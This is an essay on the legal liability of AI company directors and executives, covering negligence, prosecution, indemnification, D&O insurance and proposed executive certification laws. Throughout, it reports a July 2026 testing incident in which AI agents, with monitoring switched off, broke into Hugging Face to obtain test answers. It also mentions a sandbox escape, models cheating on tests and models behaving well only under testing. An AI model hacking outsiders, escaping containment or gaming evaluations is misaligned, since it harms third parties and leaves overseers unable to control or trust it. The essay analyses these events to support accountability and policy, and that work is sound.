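Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, and it would have a much better claim against OpenAI than against any of OpenAI's leaders. Its losses appear to be financial, while California's test for holding directors personally liable for negligence comes from a case about a physical assault. In an earlier case, *United States Liability Insurance Co. v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), the California Supreme Court noted that courts had mostly limited this kind of personal liability to physical injuries rather than financial losses.

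Booth notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid might have been much worse. If the agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, their families could have used the ordinary negligence test. They would have wanted to know who chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and no monitoring, and whether that person had heard about what happened in May.

California could also add an executive to its own suit without showing physical injury. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court held that a person who takes part in an unlawful business practice, directly or by helping others, can be liable under the Unfair Competition Law. The most useful evidence would show that an executive personally approved the assurances about strict oversight while knowing that some tests had none.

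### Why prosecution looks unlikely

The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, also pointed to the importance of knowledge and called the law on AI-enabled hacking unclear. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorized, but prosecutors would have to prove an executive's own intent, with something like a message showing that the executive knew the agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue. If OpenAI's timeline is accurate, no such message exists, because nobody connected the agents to the break-in until a week after it ended.

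The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not fill the gap, since no public-welfare statute covers the testing of AI models.

### If the model had been released

Suppose OpenAI had sold this misaligned model to customers. A customer's agent gets stuck on a task, breaks into a hospital's computers to look for a solution and shuts them down, and patients die. The leaders' exposure would depend mostly on what they knew before the release. The table assumes a Delaware company with an exculpation clause for its directors, and families who sue in California.

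| Before the release | Directors | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected the danger, and the company did no monitoring | Low if the board oversaw safety in other ways; high if it made no attempt to | Moderate: an executive who decided against monitoring may have been negligent, or even grossly negligent |
| Nobody detected the danger, despite sound monitoring | Very low | Very low; the families would have to rely on claims against the company |
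| Staff detected it but did not report it upward | Low, unless directors had discouraged bad news or knew that it was not reaching them | High for an officer who held the report back; low for a chief executive with no reason to suspect a problem |
| Staff told the chief executive, who approved the release | Low if the chief executive kept the warning from them | High for the chief executive: suits by the families, a claim by the company and possibly a manslaughter charge |
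| Staff told the board, which approved the release in breach of a statute | High: bad faith toward the company, and personal participation in the families' suits | High for a chief executive who knew of the warning and recommended or carried out the release |

The first two cases look identical to the hospital but are very different legally. A company that looked carefully and found nothing has a much better defense against a negligence claim than one that never looked, especially now that OpenAI has said publicly that monitoring would have caught its own agents. An executive at any large developer who skips such monitoring in 2027 will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

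When staff know of a danger and their superiors do not, the law generally treats the company, but not its directors, as knowing what employees learned at work. The company can therefore be clearly at fault while nobody at the top is personally liable. The July incident combined the first and third cases, since the best monitoring was not running and the signs staff noticed were not passed on effectively.

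An executive's exposure increases most when a warning reaches the chief executive, but a lot depends on how specific the warning is. Models often find ways to cheat on their tests, so a report that a new one does so is routine and gives a chief executive little reason to expect that it will break into a hospital. A report that the model had already attacked another company to get test answers would be a much clearer warning of that danger. OpenAI would also argue that the released version would have been safer than the one it tested. It found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise computer systems over 100 times rarer. A chief executive who relied on a result like that, after asking whether it held for the new model, might not have been negligent.

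In the last case, the statute mainly affects the stockholders' claim. Without the statute, that claim would probably fail if the directors had weighed the warning honestly, but the families' suits could go ahead.

### Are the later warnings red flags?

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

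This report alone is probably not a red flag in the legal sense. The directors have very likely seen it, but *Marchner* requires a violation of law, and the report describes only a danger. It is also vague, since it relays the fears of unnamed employees about unnamed models, and a director can only respond by asking management what lies behind them.

California's complaint is a better candidate because it alleges that OpenAI broke specific laws, and the board has almost certainly discussed it. If the directors investigate the allegation and conclude in good faith that the company complied, they have done their job. They would be taking a larger risk if they left the lawsuit to the lawyers and never asked whether the monitoring now works.

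A director would be most exposed by an ordinary internal memo that identifies a specific model, danger and violation. For example, before a release, the head of safety might write to the board that a particular model escaped its sandbox last month, and that the monitoring required by the company's SB 53 framework was not running then and still isn't. The Axios report makes it more likely that such memos exist, and a stockholder who inspects the board's papers after a disaster would look for them first.

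## Who pays when a director or executive loses?

The company or its insurer usually pays when a director or executive loses or settles a lawsuit. Individuals have paid out of their own pockets mostly when the company was bankrupt and its insurance was missing, too small or in dispute.

### What the company may pay

Section 145 of the Delaware Code governs indemnification, the company's payment of a director's or officer's costs. How much the company may pay depends on who brought the case.

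If an injured user, a state or a prosecutor brought the case, the company may pay a director's or executive's legal fees, settlement, judgment and fines. To qualify, the person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A person who loses may still qualify, because a judgment or conviction creates no presumption of bad faith.

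A company could therefore pay a negligence judgment against a chief executive who approved a harmful release but honestly thought the model was safe. It might also be able to pay civil penalties in a case like Florida's, where the state may not have to prove that the executive knowingly did wrong.

In a derivative suit, the company may pay legal expenses but has no power to pay the judgment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. It cannot pay a settlement either. If the company reimbursed the director, it would be paying itself. Once a court has held someone liable to the company, the company needs the court's approval to pay even that person's legal expenses.

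The decision to indemnify a current director or officer belongs to directors who are not defendants, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers or the stockholders. The company must pay the legal expenses of a director or senior officer who wins "on the merits or otherwise", for example because the plaintiff sued too late. Almost all public companies also promise to indemnify their directors as far as the law allows. After the conduct has taken place, a new board generally cannot cancel a promise in the charter or bylaws, including one that covers a former chief executive.

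Lawsuits can last for years, so the company may also pay legal fees as they arise, which is called advancement. A current director or officer only has to promise to repay the money if he or she turns out not to be entitled to indemnification. An executive accused of hiding test results from the board could therefore have the company pay for a defense until the case ends. An executive who then loses may have little money left to repay the company.

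### How directors' and officers' insurance works

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance has three parts:

- Side A pays for individuals when the company cannot or does not indemnify them.
- Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them.
- Side C covers the company's own liability, at listed companies usually only for securities lawsuits.

Side A coverage matters most in derivative suits. Delaware lets a company buy insurance against liabilities it could not indemnify, so insurers could pay the Boeing directors' settlement.

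The three parts often share one limit, so a securities settlement by the company can use up money that its directors need. Companies can buy separate Side A policies to prevent this. Legal fees also count against the limit. For example, under AIG's *Broad Form Management Liability Insurance Policy* (2023), a standard form from a large insurer, covered defense costs reduce the amount left for judgments and settlements. Because a longer case leaves less insurance money, both sides have a reason to settle early.

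AIG's form generally covers claims first made while the policy is in force, no matter when the alleged wrong took place. An executive who approves a release in 2026 and is sued in 2029 would depend on the 2029 policy, which might have worse terms.

D&O policies also usually exclude claims for bodily injury. Suits by the families of people who died after using a chatbot fall mainly under the company's general liability insurance, which normally covers executives for their work.

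### Why fraud cases settle before judgment

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance policies exclude fraud, deliberate crime and illegal personal profit, but typically only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. A settlement does not trigger the exclusion. Stockholders who prove fraud at trial may therefore lose access to the insurance money, and the defendant may not be rich enough to replace it. The defendant also wants to avoid a judgment that would end the coverage, so both sides have a strong reason to settle, even when the evidence of fraud is good.

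The leading case shows how late insurers can refuse to pay. David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole Food, took the company private in 2013 for $13.50 a share. In 2015 the Court of Chancery found that he had breached his duty of loyalty and committed fraud that drove down Dole's stock price before the deal, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). The defendants settled before that ruling became a final judgment, and also settled a federal securities suit. RSUI, which had sold Dole a $10 million layer of D&O insurance, refused to contribute.

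In *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that the insurer, RSUI, pay its full limit plus interest, more than $12 million in all, as Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds D&O Coverage Applies To Fraudulent Conduct* reports. The court held that Delaware law allows insurance for fraud and that the policy's exclusion did not apply.

The court applied Delaware law because Dole was incorporated in Delaware, even though Dole was based in California and the insurers had issued the policies there, according to JD Supra. A California court might instead apply California law, which bars insurers from covering an insured person's willful acts. The choice of law would matter just as much to the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

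Delaware also lets a company insure its leaders through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. A captive can pay a derivative settlement that the parent company could not pay directly. The Delaware Code sets conditions:

- The captive must not cover illegal personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, or a knowing violation of law, once a final judgment in the case has established it. (There is an exception if the person is still entitled to indemnification.)
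- An independent administrator, or one of the groups that may approve indemnification, must approve payments for current directors and officers.
- If the captive will help fund a derivative settlement, the notice to stockholders must disclose this.

The list of exclusions does not include bad faith, so directors who consciously ignored safety but did not knowingly break a law might be able to collect from a captive even after losing an oversight case. A captive is an obvious alternative for a rich AI developer that cannot buy enough ordinary insurance, but its protection depends on how much money the developer sets aside in it.

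### What insurers are doing about AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering two decades ago. Insurers worry, among other things, that a single faulty system can produce thousands of claims at once.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability coverage. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage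 from separate product liability coverage.

None of the three forms changes a D&O policy, but they could still hurt executives. If a family sues a chief executive over a death, the D&O insurer can point to its bodily injury exclusion and the general liability insurer to its AI exclusion. The executive would then have to rely on the company's own money.

Many insurers want the option of excluding AI. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked U.S. regulators for permission, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought exclusions from general liability policies, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers with approval may not have added the exclusions to their policies, but Alana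 McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects the filings to lead to adoption soon.

At least one insurer, Berkley, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for directors and officers (D&O), professional liability and fiduciary insurance. The exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025) warns that it could affect any organization sued for failing to disclose its use of AI properly. Cyber insurers have been less concerned, and some have added wording that confirms coverage for AI incidents (Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*).

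It is unclear how well the new exclusions would hold up in court, because some are badly drafted. The Insurer (2025) found that one company, Frederick Mutual, had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions in favor of the policyholder.

A leading AI developer would have little reason to buy a D&O policy with Berkley's exclusion, since nearly everything it does is AI development. High prices and low limits are a more likely problem. In *AI, D&O Risk, and the Limits of Underwriting*, Abrams (2026) writes that companies developing foundation models (large general models that other products run on) present a very different risk from companies that merely use AI, and that insurers disagree about how to assess it. She suggests that insurers can still ask familiar questions, such as whether the board gets regular reports on AI and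 whether the company's public statements match what it knows internally.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed rising D&O costs and warned that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance had already not covered the full $1.5 billion of the company's copyright settlement. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity. The warning is about the company's insurance, but its leaders would also be affected if a disaster left it unable to indemnify them.

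### How often outside directors have paid

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006), the best count, found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal fees that nobody reimbursed. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

Public records rarely show who paid a settlement, so the three law professors also searched the press, court decisions and enforcement releases, and called people who would know. They interviewed senior lawyers at 24 plaintiffs' firms and 67 firms that mainly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. They may have missed some cases, particularly older ones, but doubted they had missed many.

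Ten of the 13 cases involved failures of oversight. The largest payments followed the collapses of WorldCom and Enron. WorldCom's 12 outside directors paid $24.75 million. At Enron, ten outside directors paid $13 million to settle with investors, and a further $1.5 million went to settle a government suit over employees' retirement plans. In both cases, the investors' representatives insisted on personal payments.

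*Van Gorkom* was the only one of the ten cases in which the company was solvent, and even there the directors paid modest amounts. The case settled for $23.5 million, but the insurance was only $10 million. By the public account, the buyer of Trans Union paid the rest and asked each director only to give $135,000 to charity. Van Gorkom himself made the contribution for several who could not easily afford it.

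Some directors paid because their companies had no insurance. In the 1980s, some Silicon Valley companies went without it, hoping that plaintiffs would not sue them. But plaintiffs' lawyers could not find out who was insured before they sued. Two audit committee members at Ramtek, a computer graphics company, paid $300,000 plus legal fees.

Directors can have to pay part of the settlement in a derivative suit even when their company is solvent. Fuqua Industries could not legally indemnify its directors for damages, and their insurer had gone bankrupt, so some of the outside directors contributed to the settlement.

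The count is now more than twenty years old and leaves out executives, who appear more exposed. At Independent Energy, for example, the former chief executive paid most of the $2 million that individuals contributed to a settlement. The study also covers mostly suits by investors, not by injured people. Still, the main reasons for the low number, indemnification and insurance, remain. A companion article, *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, found that directors in other countries also rarely pay, despite large differences in the law.

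### What changes when the company is bankrupt

A bankrupt company usually cannot keep its promise to indemnify its directors and officers. They become creditors with a disputed claim and may have to fund their own defense unless Side A insurance pays. In one version of this problem, which Black and colleagues call "can't afford to win," a director with a good defense settles because a trial would cost more.

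A bankruptcy trustee may also be a more dangerous plaintiff than a stockholder. A trustee who takes over the company's claims does not have to own shares or persuade a judge that the board is unfit to decide whether to sue. The trustee also controls the company's records, including internal messages that a stockholder probably could not get. This is particularly bad for a chief executive who was grossly negligent, because an embarrassed board would have preferred to let the matter drop, while a trustee has every reason to sue.

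Insurance may not cover the loss, because many directors and officers (D&O) policies exclude claims by one insured party against another. The exclusion is meant to stop a company from suing its own directors to collect on the policy. Insurers sometimes argue that a bankruptcy trustee's suit is a claim by the company, though newer policies often make an exception for trustees. In one confidential case, creditors sued the directors of a bankrupt company, and the insurers raised this exclusion but eventually paid part of the settlement. Several outside directors paid a total of $300,000 to $400,000.

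Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors who were well insured and had not been dishonest faced a serious risk only in a "perfect storm". The company would have to be insolvent, with expected damages that exceeded its remaining money and insurance. Investors would need a strong securities claim, and the people most at fault would have to be rich enough to be worth pursuing.

An AI disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer could produce those conditions. Since Anthropic's November 2026 offering, its directors have also been exposed to suits under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in offering documents. An outside director who failed to investigate reasonably can be liable even if investors do not prove that the director knew a statement was false. Investors could sue if a disaster revealed that the filing had misdescribed the company's safety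 testing.

The founders of AI companies are also very rich on paper, but much of their wealth is stock in their own companies, which a bankruptcy could wipe out. Plaintiffs would get more from a founder who had sold shares before the disaster or made a fortune elsewhere.

### What nobody else can pay for

Insurers usually refuse to cover criminal fines. The company may pay them if the person meets the good-faith test, so an executive convicted under the *Park* doctrine without knowing of the violation might be reimbursed, but one convicted of fraud almost certainly would not be. Regulators can also require individuals to pay civil penalties themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission's standard settlements make defendants promise not to seek reimbursement for penalties from an insurer or employer.

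The company can pay for an executive's appeal, but the executive has to serve any sentence. The company also cannot undo an industry ban like the one on the Purdue executives, although it might compensate the person for lost pay. Black and colleagues thought that even for outside directors who perform poorly, the main threats were the time and aggravation of a lawsuit and harm to their reputations, not the loss of their own money.

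## How could a law place duties on AI executives themselves?

A law could make a named executive sign a statement about a model's safety before its release, and punish that person for signing falsely or without checking. Lawmakers already use this and similar methods in accounting, banking and pollution control. Most of the bills before Congress on general AI models would apply only to companies, although the sponsors of one say it could send executives to prison.

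### How other industries' laws reach individuals

| Law | Who answers | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 (US, 2002) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Varies; key statements cover only what the officer knows | Civil fines and a ban from running listed companies | Common, mostly alongside fraud claims |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906 | The same two officers | Knowledge that the certified report is false | 10 years in prison, or 20 if willful | Rare |
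| Senior Managers Regime (UK, 2016) | The manager in charge of the activity | Failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and an industry ban | A handful of cases |
| Causing a bank to fail (UK, 2016) | Senior managers of banks | Awareness of the risk, plus conduct far below the expected standard | 7 years in prison | No known prosecution |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | A manager named to the regulator; sometimes other officers | Failure to take all reasonable steps; for other officers, consent, connivance or neglect | 2 years in prison | No known conviction |
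| Clean Water Act (US) | "Any responsible corporate officer" | Negligence or knowledge | 1 year for a first negligent offense, 3 for a knowing one, 15 for knowingly endangering people | Regular, often at small companies |
| Pay recovery (US, 2002 and 2022) | Top two officers; since 2023, all executive officers | None on the executive's part | Return of bonuses and, for the top two, stock profits | Occasional |

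Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's two top officers to certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood. They must also certify that they have set up controls that bring important information to them. This certification about controls would be the most useful one to copy for AI, because an executive who has to vouch for the reporting system has a reason to find out whether it works. The early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 seem to have stopped well below the top.

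Section 906 adds the threat of prison, but the first big prosecution failed to convict the chief executive. After a fraud of about $2.7 billion at the hospital company HealthSouth, its former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. At the trial of the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, his lawyers blamed his subordinates, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion.

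Britain's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager of a bank, and a written statement sets out that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who ran the activity, but must prove that this person failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they took such steps, but dropped the idea before it applied to anyone.

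One British case closely resembles a careless model release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a financial regulator, fined him £81,620 in 2023.

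The offense of causing a bank to fail is much harsher. Prosecutors must prove that a senior manager took part in a decision or failed to stop it, knew the decision might bring down the bank, behaved far below the standard expected in that job, and so caused the failure. An AI version could replace the bank's collapse with another harm, such as a cyberattack that kills people. The leaders in the hospital example would probably meet the knowledge requirement, because they had read the safety team's report. It would be much harder to judge whether they fell far below the standard, because nobody has settled what a careful AI company does with such a report.

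The Online Safety Act, which governs social media and other online services, avoids some of this uncertainty by tying personal guilt to demands from the regulator, Ofcom. When Ofcom asks a company for information, it can require the company to name a senior manager, who commits an offense by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches, such as giving Ofcom false information. Officers can also be guilty if they let the company disobey certain Ofcom decisions about protecting children. By then, they have a written account of what the company must do. The Clean Water Act gives no particular person such notice, so prosecutors work out after a spill who had the authority to prevent it.

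Pay recovery does not require proof that the executive did anything wrong. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer may have to return a year's bonuses and stock profits, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although regulators never accused him of taking part in the fraud. A 2022 rule covers all executive officers of listed companies, does not require misconduct by anyone, and forbids companies to reimburse the officers.

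Both rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts, so harm caused by a model would not be enough to trigger them. An AI law would need a different trigger. For example, it could make companies hold back part of their leaders' stock for several years after a release and cancel it if the company had concealed a failed safety test.

### Which AI proposals would reach executives?

The AI Agent Accountability Act comes closest in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced it, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the main federal hacking statute, which now requires proof of a person's intent. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes two new routes to criminal and civil liability:

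- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause hacking damage recklessly.
- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face jail. But the bill places duties on "developers" and "operators", not on a particular officer. A prosecutor would probably have to show that an executive was personally a developer or operator, or had helped the company commit the offense.

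The bill would still greatly change the test for developers. Every leading developer knows that its agents can hack, so trials would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. If the bill had been law in July 2026, prosecutors could have asked why OpenAI ran the tests without its monitoring software, and would not have needed evidence that someone there wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The bill cannot apply to that incident, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

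At a hearing the day before, Hawley compared AI agents to products and said the people who made a reckless one should be responsible if it crashed a hospital emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, and he recommended strict liability for AI developers.

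Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison (TechSpot, 2026, *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI*). Under a ban, juries would not have to decide whether an executive took reasonable care, but they would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent and which of the hundreds of people who worked on it counted as its developers.

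The GUARD Act, which concerns children's use of chatbots, has gone further toward becoming law. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, and it was then placed on the full Senate's calendar. As introduced in October 2025, the bill applied to any person who offered such a chatbot knowing of the risk or recklessly disregarding it. That wording could cover an executive, but the penalty was a fine of up to $100,000, with no prison term.

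Other federal bills would increase the pressure on companies without giving executives new duties. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people bring federal product liability claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

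Dario Amodei's legislative plan also appears to place no duties on individuals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. Amodei says companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI legislation (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He would leave existing injury law in place, so people could still sue an executive who took part in a wrongful act.

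Among the states, California came closest to placing duties on AI executives with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. Early versions would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury provision that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

European proposals are mostly less specific. A bill that Lord Holmes introduced in Britain's House of Lords in March 2025 would have made businesses that develop or use AI appoint an "AI officer", but left the details to later regulations. It did not become law. The European Union's AI Act imposes fines on the companies that provide general models. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have made some damages claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic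 Liability*, 2025). In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament suggested personal liability for senior managers of online services that seriously and persistently fail to protect minors.

### A new crime for companies

Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses in Australia, wants to make companies criminally liable for serious harm their AI systems cause. His August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, models the offense on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

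Slabe's main reason is that existing crimes usually require a human with a guilty mind, a requirement an AI agent cannot meet. He also doubts that civil suits are enough. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage from the July attack instead of suing, which he considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He rejects criminal liability without fault because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

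The offense would not apply to executives, though Slabe expects a company's conviction to hurt their careers and reputations. A legislature could add a clause for officers. The Australian offenses he worked on carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a workplace death. But officers should probably not bear the burden of proof, as companies would. A company can reasonably be asked to prove that its safeguards were adequate, since it holds the evidence. A former executive may have lost access to those records, and could go to prison for failing to produce them.

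### A signed safety certification

A law could require a certification before each major release, combining the signature required by Sarbanes-Oxley with the clear assignment of responsibility in British banking rules. The chief executive would sign it, because that person can stop the release. The head of safety would sign a separate statement that the test report is complete and accurate, but would not have to say whether the company should release the model. Outside directors would receive both documents but sign neither.

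In one possible version, the chief executive would certify that:

- The chief executive has read the test report and the safety team's recommendation.
- To the chief executive's knowledge, the report omits no failed test or incident that matters to the decision.
- The company has run every test that its published framework requires, on the version it is about to release.
- Staff can send serious warnings directly to the chief executive and the board, and an attached list gives each unresolved warning and the company's answer.
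- A second attachment describes the dangers that the tests cannot rule out, how the company will watch for them, and what would make it withdraw the model.
- The chief executive believes, for stated reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Kierans and colleagues recommend a similar record of how companies weigh risks against other goals. They also see promise in the safety case, which the nuclear industry uses to argue from evidence that a plant is safe enough to run. An AI company could attach one to support the final statement.

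Penalties would depend on fault. Knowingly signing a false certification would be a crime, as it is under section 906. An executive who signed a false certification without checking it properly would owe a civil penalty, and the law could forbid the company or an insurer to pay it. A regulator might also ban that executive from approving releases for some years. An executive whose certification was honest and careful would not be liable under this law, even if the model later caused great harm.

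An executive facing the civil penalty could use the defense of diligence by showing what they did to check the statements, such as questioning the testers, asking which tests the company had skipped, and having an outside evaluator confirm the most important results. Relying on the safety team would normally be enough, but not after a warning that the team had missed something serious, which is the lesson of *Park*. In a criminal case, the prosecution would still have to prove that the executive knew the statements were false.

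If safety staff asked for another month of testing and the chief executive refused, as Florida alleges happened before GPT-4o's launch, the chief executive could still release the model but would have to list the request and answer it in writing. Deliberately leaving it out would be a crime. A plaintiff would then not need a leaked message to find out who made the decision.

A law limited to releases would have missed the July 2026 escape, which happened during testing. It would make sense to also require a shorter certification before a company runs a powerful model with its safeguards switched off. The certification could cover how the test environment is isolated and whether anyone will monitor the agents.

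### A danger that no test can detect

Some models might behave well during tests and badly afterward. Slabe cites a report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that leading models routinely try to cheat on their tasks. A good test score may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do in a hospital.

The certification deals with this by requiring the executive to be honest about what the tests can't show. Suppose the attachment says that no available test can rule out an agent breaking into other computers when it gets stuck, and that the company will monitor for it. If an agent later does this, the certification was still true and the chief executive has not broken this law. But a statement that testing had eliminated the risk would be false, and the executive would have no reasonable basis for it.

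The duty would continue after the release. If the company learned of a new danger, the chief executive would have a short time to correct the certification, perhaps the 72 hours that New York will allow for reporting serious incidents. An executive who could not have known about the danger at release could then be liable for failing to disclose it later.

This still lets a company take an enormous risk, as long as it describes the risk accurately. The leaders in the hospital example would probably comply. If legislators think some risks are unacceptable even when fully disclosed, they need to ban those releases or give a regulator the power to refuse them. Strict liability for the company, which Ohm supports, could compensate victims when no executive was at fault.

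### Would safety staff take the blame?

The head of safety is closest to the evidence and so is the easiest person to blame. At HealthSouth, the finance chief went to prison, while the chief executive was acquitted of the same fraud. At TSB, the chief information officer is the only executive known to have paid a fine over the bank's failed IT migration. Chief executives who certify financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley often ask their subordinates to sign internal certifications first, which spreads the risk to them. If heads of safety faced prison for an honest misjudgment, good candidates might refuse the job.

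Separating the two signatures answers part of this objection. The head of safety would be responsible for reporting the results truthfully, and the chief executive for deciding what to do about them. The law could also protect staff who record objections and bar the chief executive from delegating the signature. A chief executive could still say, perhaps truthfully, that subordinates had hidden the problem. Having to vouch for the reporting system would make that defense harder, though Scrushy had to certify his company's controls too.

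### Would executives hide the danger?

An executive who can go to prison for ignoring a warning may prefer not to receive one. Staff could move discussions to phone calls, skip tests likely to produce bad news, or write reports too bland for anyone to object to. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

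A certification law could reduce this danger by setting minimum tests, letting outside evaluators speak to staff, and making it an offense to destroy required records or deliberately avoid creating them. Certification also helps honest executives. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite's Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) notes that a well-drafted certification can support an officer's defense.

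The problem would remain, because an injured user could still quote the attached warnings in a lawsuit. Congress could limit liability for companies that disclose dangers candidly. Kierans and colleagues point to the American nuclear industry, where a cap on liability gives companies a reason to accept strict safety standards. Amodei's plan would rule out a complete shield from liability. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using the list of warnings to prove negligence but let them use the underlying tests and messages. This would encourage candor but might deprive plaintiffs of the clearest evidence that the chief executive knew of the danger.

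### Is the science too immature?

AI companies have no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, whereas accountants had agreed on standards before Congress required executives to certify their companies' accounts. It would be unfair to imprison an executive for violating a standard that experts dispute, and after a disaster a prosecutor could find an expert to testify that they would have run one more test.

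Civil courts have long judged conduct without detailed rules. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue that voluntary AI standards can also help a court decide what is reasonable. A court might ask whether an AI company could cheaply have run the monitoring software it already had.

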